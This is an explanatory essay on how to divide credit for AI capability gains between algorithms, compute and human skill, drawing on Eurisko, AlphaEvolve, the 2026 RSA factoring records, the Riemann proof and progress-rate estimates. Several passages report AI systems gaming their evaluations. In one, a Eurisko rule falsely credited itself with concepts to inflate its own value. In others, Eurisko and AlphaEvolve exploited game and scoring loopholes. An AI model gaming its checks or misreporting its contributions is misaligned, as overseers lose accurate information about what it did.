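# Whether AI capability gains come from algorithms or from the skill of the people who build and operate them

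## What counts as the algorithm's work and what counts as people's

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved because researchers have found better training procedures, companies have bought more computing power and gathered better data, and people have become better at building and using the systems. How much each has contributed is an open question in AI research and forecasting. The answer matters because a gain from a better machine may continue without further human effort, but one from skilled people continues only while they, or something able to replace them, keep supplying the skill.

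Credit for the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is hard to divide. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a mathematical argument. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified the proof as correct a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

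Either the program or its user could be credited with the proof. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*, he says he knows little about automorphic forms, the branch of mathematics on which the proof rests. But in a letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he had the pair combining two ideas from a simplified "toy" setting and guided them to the matching situation in the real problem before Claude pulled ahead. Some credit could also go to the model's makers, for whom Alpöge works, and to the hardware, though nobody outside the company knows how much the hardware contributed. Alpöge has published neither his prompts nor his compute budget, and Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, by Ben Cohen and Joshua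 Robinson, concluded that "it remains unclear exactly who did what".

Observers have divided the credit according to their own views. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz spoke of a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a newspaper report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Poppastring's blog post *the tool is not the author* responded more bluntly to an earlier result by the same pair, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. It listed Alpöge's degrees and prizes and argued that press coverage centred on the model had things backwards.

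A result from August 2026 suggests the opposite. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. The first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to try again, and over the next day and a half sent little beyond variants of "keep going". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero, but it raised the proven minimum share of those zeros that lie in the predicted place from 41.6% to 67.2%. The user did not have to be an expert to get a new result in a difficult field, but the result still depended on experts' work. The argument joins a recent series of papers by four mathematicians to a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri, and two of Anthropic's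 own mathematicians then checked it. The August and November cases are not a fair comparison of users, since the August problem was much harder and the model may have been a different one.

Disputes over whether to credit an algorithm or the people behind it are older than language models. Eurisko, a discovery program of the early 1980s, prompted one about how much credit its author deserved. Getting beyond anecdotes requires specifying who or what could deserve credit.

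### The inputs, and where people come in

The *algorithm* is the procedure for training or running a system. It includes the architecture (the layout of the network), the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network's internal numbers during training), and the rest of the training recipe. *Data* are the texts, images and worked examples the system learns from. *Compute* is the quantity of calculation, and *training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Builder skill* is the ability of researchers and engineers to invent, implement and tune AI systems. *Operator skill* is the ability of the person using a finished system to choose tasks for it, instruct it, and check and correct its output.

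Researchers usually measure improvements in method by how much compute they save. If an old method needs 3 × 10²² FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 10²², the *compute-equivalent gain* is 3, the factor by which the requirement fell. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by all such gains so far, so a company that uses 10²³ FLOP with the new method has the same effective compute as one that uses 3 × 10²³ with the old. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives these definitions and argues that the common label for such gains, "algorithmic progress", is probably a misnomer, because much of the gain may come from better data. The ratio between two amounts of compute also can't show whether a team found a better method or learned to use the same method well.

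Human skill enters at four points.

1. **Inventing a method.** Somebody has to think of the new architecture or training technique. Much of this depends on *research taste*, skill in choosing which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing, since a laboratory can afford to test only a few of the ideas it has.
2. **Implementing and tuning it.** A method on paper has to become working code, and then somebody has to find the settings at which it works best. That search is *tuning*. A typical setting is the learning rate, the size of the step by which the optimizer changes the network. A good new method with a bad learning rate can lose to an old one with a good learning rate, and an onlooker would then blame the algorithm.
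3. **Setting up a finished model for a task.** Models rarely work bare. Around them stands a *scaffold*: the software, tools and instructions that let a model run programs, search files or divide a job among copies of itself.
4. **Directing it in use.** Alpöge's choice of which ideas to combine belongs to this point, and so do Sumner's messages of encouragement.

Inventing and tuning depend on builders' skill, and directing depends on operators' skill. Either group can do the setting up, since companies ship scaffolds with their models and users write their own. The model can also do it. In the August session, Claude ran about 60 subordinate copies of itself, with a division of labour that an engineer would have had to design a few years earlier. By Anthropic's count, two copies developed the key ideas, 13 fed ideas to those two, 30 looked for new ideas and failed, 13 checked arguments and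 two helped to write the paper.

Evidence about one of the four points can be irrelevant to another. If novices got the same results from a model as experts do, that would be evidence about how much users' skill in directing the model matters, but not about whether the company could have trained it without its best engineers.

### Why the credit has no single correct division

Even complete records of the Riemann work, with every prompt and every processor-hour, would not let us divide the credit between the algorithm and people by percentage. The biologist Richard Lewontin explained why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), a paper about genes and environment. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, the count makes no sense, because neither contribution produces any wall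 without the other. Inputs to AI, such as algorithms and compute, often depend on each other in this way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023 to algorithmic changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

A small invented example shows what happens to the arithmetic. A group of people gets a new AI tool and also learns a new way of using such tools. Their scores on some test are:

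| | Old use | New use |
|---|---|---|
| **Old tool** | 40 | 45 |
| **New tool** | 60 | 80 |

The score rises 40 points in total, from 40 to 80, and the share credited to the tool depends on which change is counted first. If the tool changes first, the score goes from 40 to 60, so the tool accounts for 20 points, or half the gain, and the change in use accounts for the other 20. If the use changes first, the score goes from 40 to 45, so better use accounts for 5 points. The new tool then raises the score from 45 to 80 and accounts for 35 points, or seven eighths of the gain.

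The new tool alone adds 20 points and the new use alone adds 5, but together they add 40. The extra 15 points are hard to assign because neither change produces them alone. Crediting the changes one at a time assigns those points to whichever comes second.

A standard way to divide such a gain is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition. It is the average of what an input adds across every order in which the inputs could be introduced. The tool's share is then (20 + 35) / 2 = 27.5 points, and the share of better use is (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5. These add up to the full 40 points, with the surplus of 15 split equally between the two.

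*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) fits a statistical model to image classifiers. It computes Shapley values because the model's inputs interact, so the coefficients don't directly give each input's share of the improvement. In most of its estimates, growth in compute accounts for 30% to 55% of the improvement, and better algorithms account for a roughly similar share. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies the same method to text.

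The averaging splits the surplus equally by a convention about fairness, which the four scores can't justify. The answer also depends on the scale of measurement. If the scores in the example are percentages, converting them to log odds, a scale on which the last few points before 100% count for more, lowers the tool's share from 69% to 67%. The vision study's results were robust to the same conversion, but other results may not be. The method also needs a score for every combination of inputs. Two inputs require four scores and five require 32, most of which nobody has observed, so in practice researchers estimate them with a fitted model.

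The Shapley value divides the whole gain among the inputs on its list, which in the vision study were algorithms, compute and data. Builder skill was not listed, so whatever it contributed was credited to those three, probably mostly to algorithms. "Algorithmic progress" in such a table therefore does not mean progress that happened without people.

Researchers can also test the missing combinations, instead of dividing up credit for past gains. In an *ablation*, they remove or revert one component of a system and measure how much performance drops. Meaningness' essay *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* argues that a better score counts as scientific progress only once somebody knows where the improvement came from, and that finding out requires testing many variants of the program on many variants of the task. Experiments that give different users the same model, or different models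 the same prompts, also fill in cells of the table above.

### Sutton and Brooks

The best-known argument about human contributions to AI took place within a single week of March 2019. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argued that over seventy years of research, general methods able to use more compute have eventually beaten methods that rely on what people know about a subject, and by a wide margin. He attributed this to the falling price of compute. The available compute hardly changes during one research project, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in knowledge. Over a somewhat longer period, compute becomes far cheaper, and the hand-built knowledge gets in the way of methods that could use the extra compute.

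In each of Sutton's examples, built-in human knowledge helped at first and later held back progress. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how good players understand the game. Go programs followed the same course twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical models overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced features that people had designed by hand.

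The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that the human ingenuity had moved somewhere else. His main example was the convolutional network, the type of system behind the great successes in image labelling. People designed its front end to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, and making a network learn this from scratch would take many times more computation. When designers left something out, people had to make up for it later. One network mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a speed limit sign, an error no driver would make, since stop signs are red. Brooks wrote that collecting and labelling enough pictures to fix this builds in knowledge just as much as programming a sense of colour would. A person also has to choose the architecture and the training regime for each problem. Brooks wanted all the resources counted, including energy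 and money, and thought that the demand for compute was pushing AI beyond the reach of universities and could not be sustained.

The evidence so far goes against Brooks on that last point. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year. His point about ingenuity has held up much better. Epoch AI's essay reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and training environments, and that one supplier of training data, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Human work has been relocated on a large scale, as Brooks described, although some of it has since shifted to models, which now generate part of the data that other models train on.

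Sutton and Brooks disagree less than their titles suggest. Both mention convolution, which Brooks calls the essence of the method and Sutton treats as one of the few built-in notions that modern vision systems retain. Sutton is arguing about which human contributions keep their value as compute grows. The people who lose out in his account are experts who tried to build their knowledge of chess or phonetics into the program. But people also wrote the chess search program and designed its special hardware, and *The Bitter Lesson* doesn't show that they were dispensable. Sutton's closing advice to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover things for themselves is still about where skilled people should apply their skill.

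### The forecasting argument

Much of the interest in dividing the credit between algorithms and people comes from an argument about the future. According to this argument, AI capability has grown steadily for years because of better algorithms running on more hardware, so it will keep growing, or accelerate, without any need for more skilled people. A related argument holds that whoever has the strongest AI system will dominate everyone else, which also assumes that the system matters more than the people using it.

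Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with advisers from more than 30 countries. They say that current trends are consistent with continued improvement, but find it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, keep its pace or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI begins to speed up AI research. Some people think the Riemann proof has strengthened the case for acceleration. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, responded to the proof by arguing that the methods behind it should generalise to anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* likens such proofs to the mathematical work of improving models, but acknowledges that the ability may not reach far beyond mathematics and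 code.

The objection is to the second premise. If part of the past growth was people's work, the trend line includes their contribution as well as the machine's, and extending it assumes that their efforts will continue and improve as before. In the example of the two tools, an observer who saw only the first and last scores would report a gain of 40 points. If nobody had learned the new way of using the tool, the gain would have been 20. A forecast that assumes people's skill will stay the same should therefore use 20. The Shapley value of 27.5 is too high for that forecast because it gives the tool half of a surplus that appears only when people also get better at using it.

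Defenders of the forecast reply that AI may be able to automate the people's share too. If AI systems can invent methods, tune them, build scaffolds and direct other AI systems, it doesn't matter that humans used to do this work. The strongest version of this argument is the hypothesis of a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes them better at improving it, and progress accelerates without any additional hardware.

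The reply is that people did part of the work but could be replaced, which has to be true at all four points, not just the easiest. The usual measure is *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work, so an uplift of 2x means the work takes half the time. If writing and tuning code takes half the time of a research project and AI gives an uplift of 2x on that half alone, the whole project takes three quarters as long, an uplift of 1.33x. Even if the coding took no time, the project would only go twice as fast, because people would still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results at their old pace.

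## Case reports of people and programs succeeding together

Many claims about what people contribute to AI rest on case reports, which are accounts of a single success, usually by someone who took part in it. In an early case, Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for a national war-game tournament, which he won in 1981 and 1982. He estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and he described his methods in enough detail for others to examine the basis for that estimate. The case came up again in a 2008 debate about how quickly AI might grow.

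### How Eurisko won a war game

In the game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. Each ship requires about fifty decisions on things such as armour, engines, fuel and weapons, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* (1983) that tactics mattered little in most battles because the designs of the two fleets had already decided the outcome. Nobody connected with the program had played the game or seen it played before the first tournament.

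Eurisko kept its knowledge in *units*, records of about half a page with labelled slots. Lenat entered 146 of them by hand for this game, covering weapons, kinds of damage and the idea of a game itself. The unit for energy guns had a slot that rated their usefulness on a ship from 0 to 1,000, which Lenat initially set to 500. Many simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to these guns. Ships that relied on them kept losing, and Eurisko lowered the value to 100.

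Lenat supplied the starting fleet of twenty large ships with one huge gun each. Eurisko randomly changed the number of ships, their size or their weapons, discarded any fleet that broke the game's rules, and simulated a battle, which took between 2 and 30 minutes. It then compared the winner with the loser and wrote several general rules, such as "more armour is better", each of which would have predicted the winner. It checked these against the records of past battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that followed one and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The surviving rules restricted later changes, so the search became less random over time.

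Johnson (1984), a journalist who interviewed Lenat, put the number of battles at about 10,000 over several weeks in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. Lenat reported 1,300 hours of computing, which would allow about eight minutes a battle, though his figure may include work for the second tournament.

The resulting fleet had 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, while most opponents brought about twenty agile ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, the enemy sank about 15 of Lenat's ships in the first exchange of fire and lost five of its own. After four exchanges, Lenat had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. Some of the oddest parts of the fleet began as accidents. In one simulation, a lifeboat was the only survivor on its side, and nothing could hit it. Eurisko made a rule of including such a ship, then found a strange, otherwise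 useless design that could destroy one if an opponent also used it.

Every morning, Lenat read through Eurisko's overnight results, deleted rules he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. Johnson describes an incident that shows why this supervision was needed. During one run, Eurisko created a rule that did nothing except search for the most highly rated new concepts and enter its own name in the slot for their creator. The rule's worth kept rising as if it were a valuable find, and a person had to notice that Eurisko's record of what had created each concept was wrong.

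Lenat also played the matches. His opponent in the 1981 final had heavy armour too, but had no ship fast enough to be unhittable and none that could hit Lenat's unhittable ship. Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave that ship at the front, withdraw and repair the others, and restart the battle as many times as he liked. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

### What the 60/40 estimate counts

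Lenat explained the estimate by saying that Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the rest and sometimes caught errors that would have wasted enormous amounts of the program's time. He also wrote that neither of them could have won alone, which is hard to reconcile with the percentages. If neither could win alone, whichever joins second turns a loss into a win, so the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. Lenat gave no calculation behind the 60 percent figure, and it is best read as his impression of who did more.

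It is also unclear which of his contributions Lenat was counting. The estimate directly follows his description of the morning corrections, which suggests that he meant his work as Eurisko's operator. But he also built Eurisko, and much of what looks like the program's share comes from that work. Eurisko's predecessor, AM (Automated Mathematician), made discoveries by altering short pieces of code in the programming language LISP. Lenat later concluded that this had worked only because LISP and mathematics are so closely related that altering the code for one useful concept often produced another. When he tried the same alterations on rules of thumb, the results were almost always useless or worse. He and his colleagues therefore created a new language for Eurisko in which a small change to a rule usually produced another meaningful rule. Lenat attributed Eurisko's apparent ability to learn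 from battles to this choice of notation, not to any new technique for generalising.

Sceptics have suggested that the victories came about because the game was vulnerable to anyone who simulated enough battles on a computer and cared only about winning, while many of the other players had come to role-play. Lenat's own paper supports part of this view. He wrote that Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules, which perhaps had little application to real naval design. For example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was enough for the ship to fight on as before.

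Computing power alone had not been enough for the game's designers. They had built a detailed model using linear programming, a standard optimisation method, and concluded from it that about twenty giant ships were best. But linear programming optimises fixed formulas and does not learn from fighting battles. A random search connected to Lenat's simulator might also have found the armoured swarm. Lenat thought this unlikely because there were far too many possible fleets to sample at random, but he doesn't report having tried it.

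Lenat mentions that a similar but less extreme fleet took second place, and he gives no sign that its player had a program like Eurisko. If the player didn't, a person had arrived at heavy armour and few large guns without one. Eurisko's advantage in the final was then a handful of special ships and a loophole about repairs, a much smaller contribution than the whole design.

The choice of game mattered as well. Lenat ran Eurisko on elementary mathematics for about 500 hours. It considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, but it found no powerful new rules specific to the subject. Lenat suspected that too many great minds had already explored it. The same program and operator had much more to discover in a recent game with a thick rulebook.

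The second tournament is better evidence for Eurisko than the first. The organisers prohibited repairs and made other changes, and by Lenat's account in Johnson they announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament, which in 1981 would not have been enough time to find a winning fleet. Many of the old designs were now illegal or useless, but most of Eurisko's general rules still held. One of them, to prefer nearly extreme solutions, quickly led to a ship with almost no defences, which proved decisive in the final. Most of the new fleet was fast and had no armour. The program had evidently learned something that still worked after the loopholes of 1981 were closed, although Lenat had spent a year learning about the game too. The organisers then asked him not to come back and said they would discontinue the tournament if he won a third time.

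Nobody appears to have reproduced the win. People interested in the case have proposed giving the same rules to ordinary machine learning or evolutionary search, and a complete list of the 1981 fleet survives for comparison, but nobody seems to have followed up on the proposal. For decades outsiders could not examine Eurisko itself, because Lenat never released its code and later said he had kept no copy. His files in a Stanford archive stayed behind a password until his death in 2023. That November, a programmer who goes by White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the archive held both programs, along with files related to Traveller. Another enthusiast has since run Eurisko on a revived version of its original software "with almost no changes".

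The recovery of Eurisko shows that the program was real and that it runs, but not how much of the credit belongs to Lenat and how much to the program. Settling that would require repeating the fleet search without anyone correcting it each morning, and again with a plain random search in place of Eurisko's rules. If a saved copy of the 1981 units turns up, historians could also count how many list Lenat as their creator and how many list one of the program's own rules, though the count would leave out the rules he deleted.

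### AlphaEvolve and expert hints

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve loosely resembles Eurisko. Both propose variations, test them and build on the ones that do best, but in AlphaEvolve a language model writes the variations, which are changes to computer code. Lenat had to type in background knowledge, much of which the model has already learned from text that other people wrote.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (November 2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner describe trying AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They report that including an expert's insightful hint in the prompt almost always led to a significantly better result. The system tended to keep the gist of the hint and make the most of it. They thought the best results overall came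 from combining human expertise with AlphaEvolve's computational capacity.

This is stronger evidence about the operator than Lenat's, because anyone with access can run a problem with a hint and then without it. It also comes from dozens of problems, including some on which the system made no improvement. But the four researchers offer their remark about hints as a lesson from experience and do not quantify the average gain. They are more definite about hardware. On a problem where they varied the number of copies searching in parallel, more copies found good solutions sooner but used more computation in total.

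People also had to write the program that scores candidate solutions for each problem. AlphaEvolve, like Eurisko, exploited any weakness it found in the scoring. A design that used a loophole could win Eurisko's tournament, but in mathematics using one is an error, so the researchers had to tighten the scoring and start again.

### The factoring records of 2026

In September 2026 two people used AI agents to break a record in cryptography that had stood since 2020. The task is to find the two prime factors of a number from a published series of challenges named after RSA, an encryption method that would fail if such factoring were easy. The old record was an 829-bit number. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with Devin, the company's coding agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. PostQuantum.com's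 *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs) and used machines that would otherwise have stood idle.

The agents supplied engineering, the second of the four points at which skill enters, quickly enough that two records were broken within 16 days. Neither record required a new idea about factoring. The best known method for numbers of this size, the number field sieve, dates from around 1990, and specialists have spent the decades since turning it into efficient software.

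It is harder to say how much of the advance came from that engineering. The standard formula for the sieve's running time implies that an 896-bit number takes six or seven times as much work as an 829-bit one. Six years of hardware improvements and access to a data centre full of idle GPUs could have provided much of the extra computing power. A skilled team with the same machines but no agent might have set the same records some months later, or might never have thought the project worth months of work. If the second is true, the agents' main contribution was to reduce the labour of a known but tedious job enough to make it worth doing.

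### Who did what in the Riemann proof

The most celebrated of these cases has the least documentation. The main evidence on how Levent Alpöge and Claude divided the work on the Riemann hypothesis is a four-page note that Alpöge wrote and published with the code.

The proof adapts a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers, using a technique from calculus that has no counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced this technique with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another.

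Alpöge takes credit for choosing the approach and credits Claude with one step in particular, the length of the chain. In extracts that Mowshowitz reprints, Alpöge writes that for a sum running up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, and that this one line should make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". It is less clear who thought of using a chain at all. Hindustan Times credits Alpöge, but according to the note, the ideas from the "toy" setting led "us" to it.

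Alpöge also can't describe everything that Claude did. According to a footnote, the account of Claude's parts draws on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". Alpöge fell behind near the end of the work and is therefore a poor source on how it was finished, and readers can't consult the prompts because they are unpublished.

Alpöge and Claude both relied on much earlier work. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which many people built over several years. Some of the earlier work was generated by AI. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with a result related to Stepanov's method, which OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced as part of a large release of AI-generated mathematics.

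Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, concludes that current AI could not have found the proof alone. The August session, in which Jarred Sumner mostly told Claude to keep going, offers some support. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that none of the approaches Claude tried in that session offered a path to the hypothesis itself. An expert who chose a more promising direction would have helped a lot at that point. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of guidance and OpenAI's October release, in which most of 377 results came from a single prompt. Expert guidance is therefore not necessary for every hard result. Testing whether it was necessary for this one would require running the same model with the same computing budget but without Alpöge, and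 Anthropic has published no such run.

Claude's abilities were still uneven at the end. When asked to put the proof into words, it produced some 250,000 pages that Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'", according to Hindustan Times. Mowshowitz's newsletter reported that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the formal proof to 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. The division of labour as of 20 November was already changing by the end of the month.

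### What a single success leaves out

Set side by side, the cases have similar outlines, although people did less of the detailed work in the recent ones.

| | People involved | Program | Earlier work | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Eurisko** | Built the program, entered the rules and a first fleet, corrected it daily, played the matches | Designed fleets, tested them, wrote design rules | LISP, AM, the game's rulebooks | One or more Xerox 1100 workstations, 1,300 hours |
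| **AlphaEvolve** | Chose problems, wrote scoring programs and hints | Wrote and improved code that searches for solutions | Best known solutions, the text behind the language model | Many processors in parallel |
| **RSA records** | Chose the target and set the agents to work | Adapted software to GPUs | The number field sieve, open-source factoring software | Idle GPUs |
| **Riemann hypothesis** | Chose the approach and the setting | Found the chain's length and worked out much of the rest | Stepanov's argument, Lean and its library, OpenAI's October result | Undisclosed |

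Case reports of this kind are good evidence that a person or program contributed. Lenat could point to the rules he deleted, and Alpöge can point to the √X. The reports are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without that contribution, because each event happened only once, with all the contributions present.

Occasionally a rival's work hints at whether the program was needed, as with the fleet that came second in 1981. Another example is a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. Off the Kuff records that Masullo's former adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called the draft credible and without major gaps, but Torres notes that readers using AI models had reported problems in it within about eight hours of its release. Claude may have been indispensable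 unless the draft can be repaired, which would show that a person working alone could have proved the hypothesis and that Claude's contribution was to prove it sooner.

The people who report these cases also have a stake in them. Lenat wrote Eurisko, Lu and Weis work for the companies whose agents they used, Alpöge works for the maker of Claude, and Google DeepMind staff helped write the AlphaEvolve study. Their accounts may still be true, and Lenat gave his program the smaller share of the credit. But they had unusual access to the tools, and often to the hardware, so their results are a poor guide to what an outsider of equal skill could have done.

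The larger gap is that failed projects are rarely reported. The AlphaEvolve study is useful partly because it includes problems on which the system made no progress, and Anthropic counted the failed ideas in the August session, but both projects also had a success to announce. Alpöge's guidance looks decisive because it ended in a proof. To judge how much such guidance usually adds, we would need to know how many equally able mathematicians spent the same months giving Claude equally sensible advice on other problems and got nowhere, and few of them have any reason to write it up.

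## Statistical comparisons of released language models

Developers have released hundreds of language models with known dates, sizes and test scores. Researchers have compared these models to estimate how much of the improvement in AI came from more compute and how much from everything else. This sample is much larger than a few celebrated successes, but it still leaves out most failures because developers rarely release bad models.

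Researchers collect each model's release date, training compute and score on a test. They estimate how much the extra compute should have raised scores, and attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth not due to additional labour and capital, which economists use to measure productivity. In AI, the remainder includes the effects of better architectures, but also of cleaner data, better tuning, fewer engineering mistakes and training on questions like those in the test.

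### The 22,000x estimate

The standard reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted passages from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The measure of prediction error is the *loss*. They started from a known relationship between loss and size:

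L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants. Adding parameters or text lowers the loss towards a floor, E. Ho's team multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar date, so that a later model behaves as though it were larger and trained on more text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth of those two factors shows how quickly the compute needed for a given loss has fallen.

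"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is equivalent to increasing compute by a little under 3x a year. Extrapolating from the best-fitting versions of its statistical model, the paper estimates a total compute-equivalent gain of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period. In a Shapley analysis, scaling accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance and algorithms for 5% to 40%.

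Nobody has observed a gain of 22,000x, and no comparison in the dataset shows even 10,000x. Researchers have since retrained models and traced much of the total to a few changes that help mainly in large training runs. The paper also acknowledges that it can't separate better data from better use of the same data. Its equation includes the date but not the developer, so if engineers everywhere became better at their jobs between 2014 and 2023, the fitted trend would rise just as it would if someone invented a new architecture.

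### What happens when laboratories differ

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that the equation treats every laboratory in a given year as equally good. A simplified version with only one input, data, shows why this matters:

ln L = constant − β ln D − g × (years elapsed)

In this equation, β measures how much additional data helps, and g measures how much models improve in a year with data held fixed. The rate of progress is g / β, which expresses a year's improvement as the amount of extra data that would have produced the same gain. If g and β are both 0.04, a year of progress is equivalent to having 2.7 times as much data. If β is instead 0.37 and g is unchanged, a year is equivalent to having only 1.1 times as much.

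If laboratories with better methods tend to use smaller datasets, because they can compete without huge ones, then models trained on small datasets will perform surprisingly well. The fit then underestimates the effect of data, so its estimate of β is too low and its estimate of the rate of progress is too high. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, the errors are reversed. Whitfill gives reasons to expect either pattern and doesn't claim to know which is stronger.

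The published rate may be too high. Experiments that hold the method fixed put β at about 0.37, but Ho's team got about 0.04, so progress could be overstated by a factor of nine. If that factor applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be more than six years instead of eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho's team had attributed the discrepancy to the sizes of the models in their sample. Whitfill also ran simulations with a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between a laboratory's quality and its data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

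Builder skill is one of the main ways laboratories differ, so leaving it out of the equation hides its contribution and can also distort the estimates for the other factors. Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding cases where something outside a laboratory's control changed its compute but not the quality of its algorithms.

### Estimates that include post-training

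Ho's 2024 estimate covers only *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Developers have since put much more effort into *post-training*, which is any further training, such as rewarding the model for solving problems correctly. Companies publish little about how much compute post-training uses, so later estimates cover it only partly.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models within three of Meta's Llama families, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. This partly answers Whitfill, because differences between laboratories can't affect a comparison within one family. They then estimated that frontier models, the most capable of their time, improved by about 6x a year beyond what their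 compute predicted. But they measured the effect of compute on just twelve models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives 4x a year and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20x, a difference the researchers could not explain.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher took a simpler approach. For each of several levels of ability, he found the models that had reached it with the least compute so far and fitted a trend line to them. For 2023 to 2025, the median line implied that compute efficiency improved 16x a year, and a weighted average implied about 60x. Individual lines ranged from about 2x to 30,000x. Overall, Scher estimated 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. In the comments, a critic argued that later models were more likely to have been optimised for the tests, and Scher accepted this as an important limitation.

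Scher measured how little training compute developers need to reach a level of ability that someone else has already reached. Progress of this kind can be much faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can use *distillation*, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability for about 3% of the training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher.

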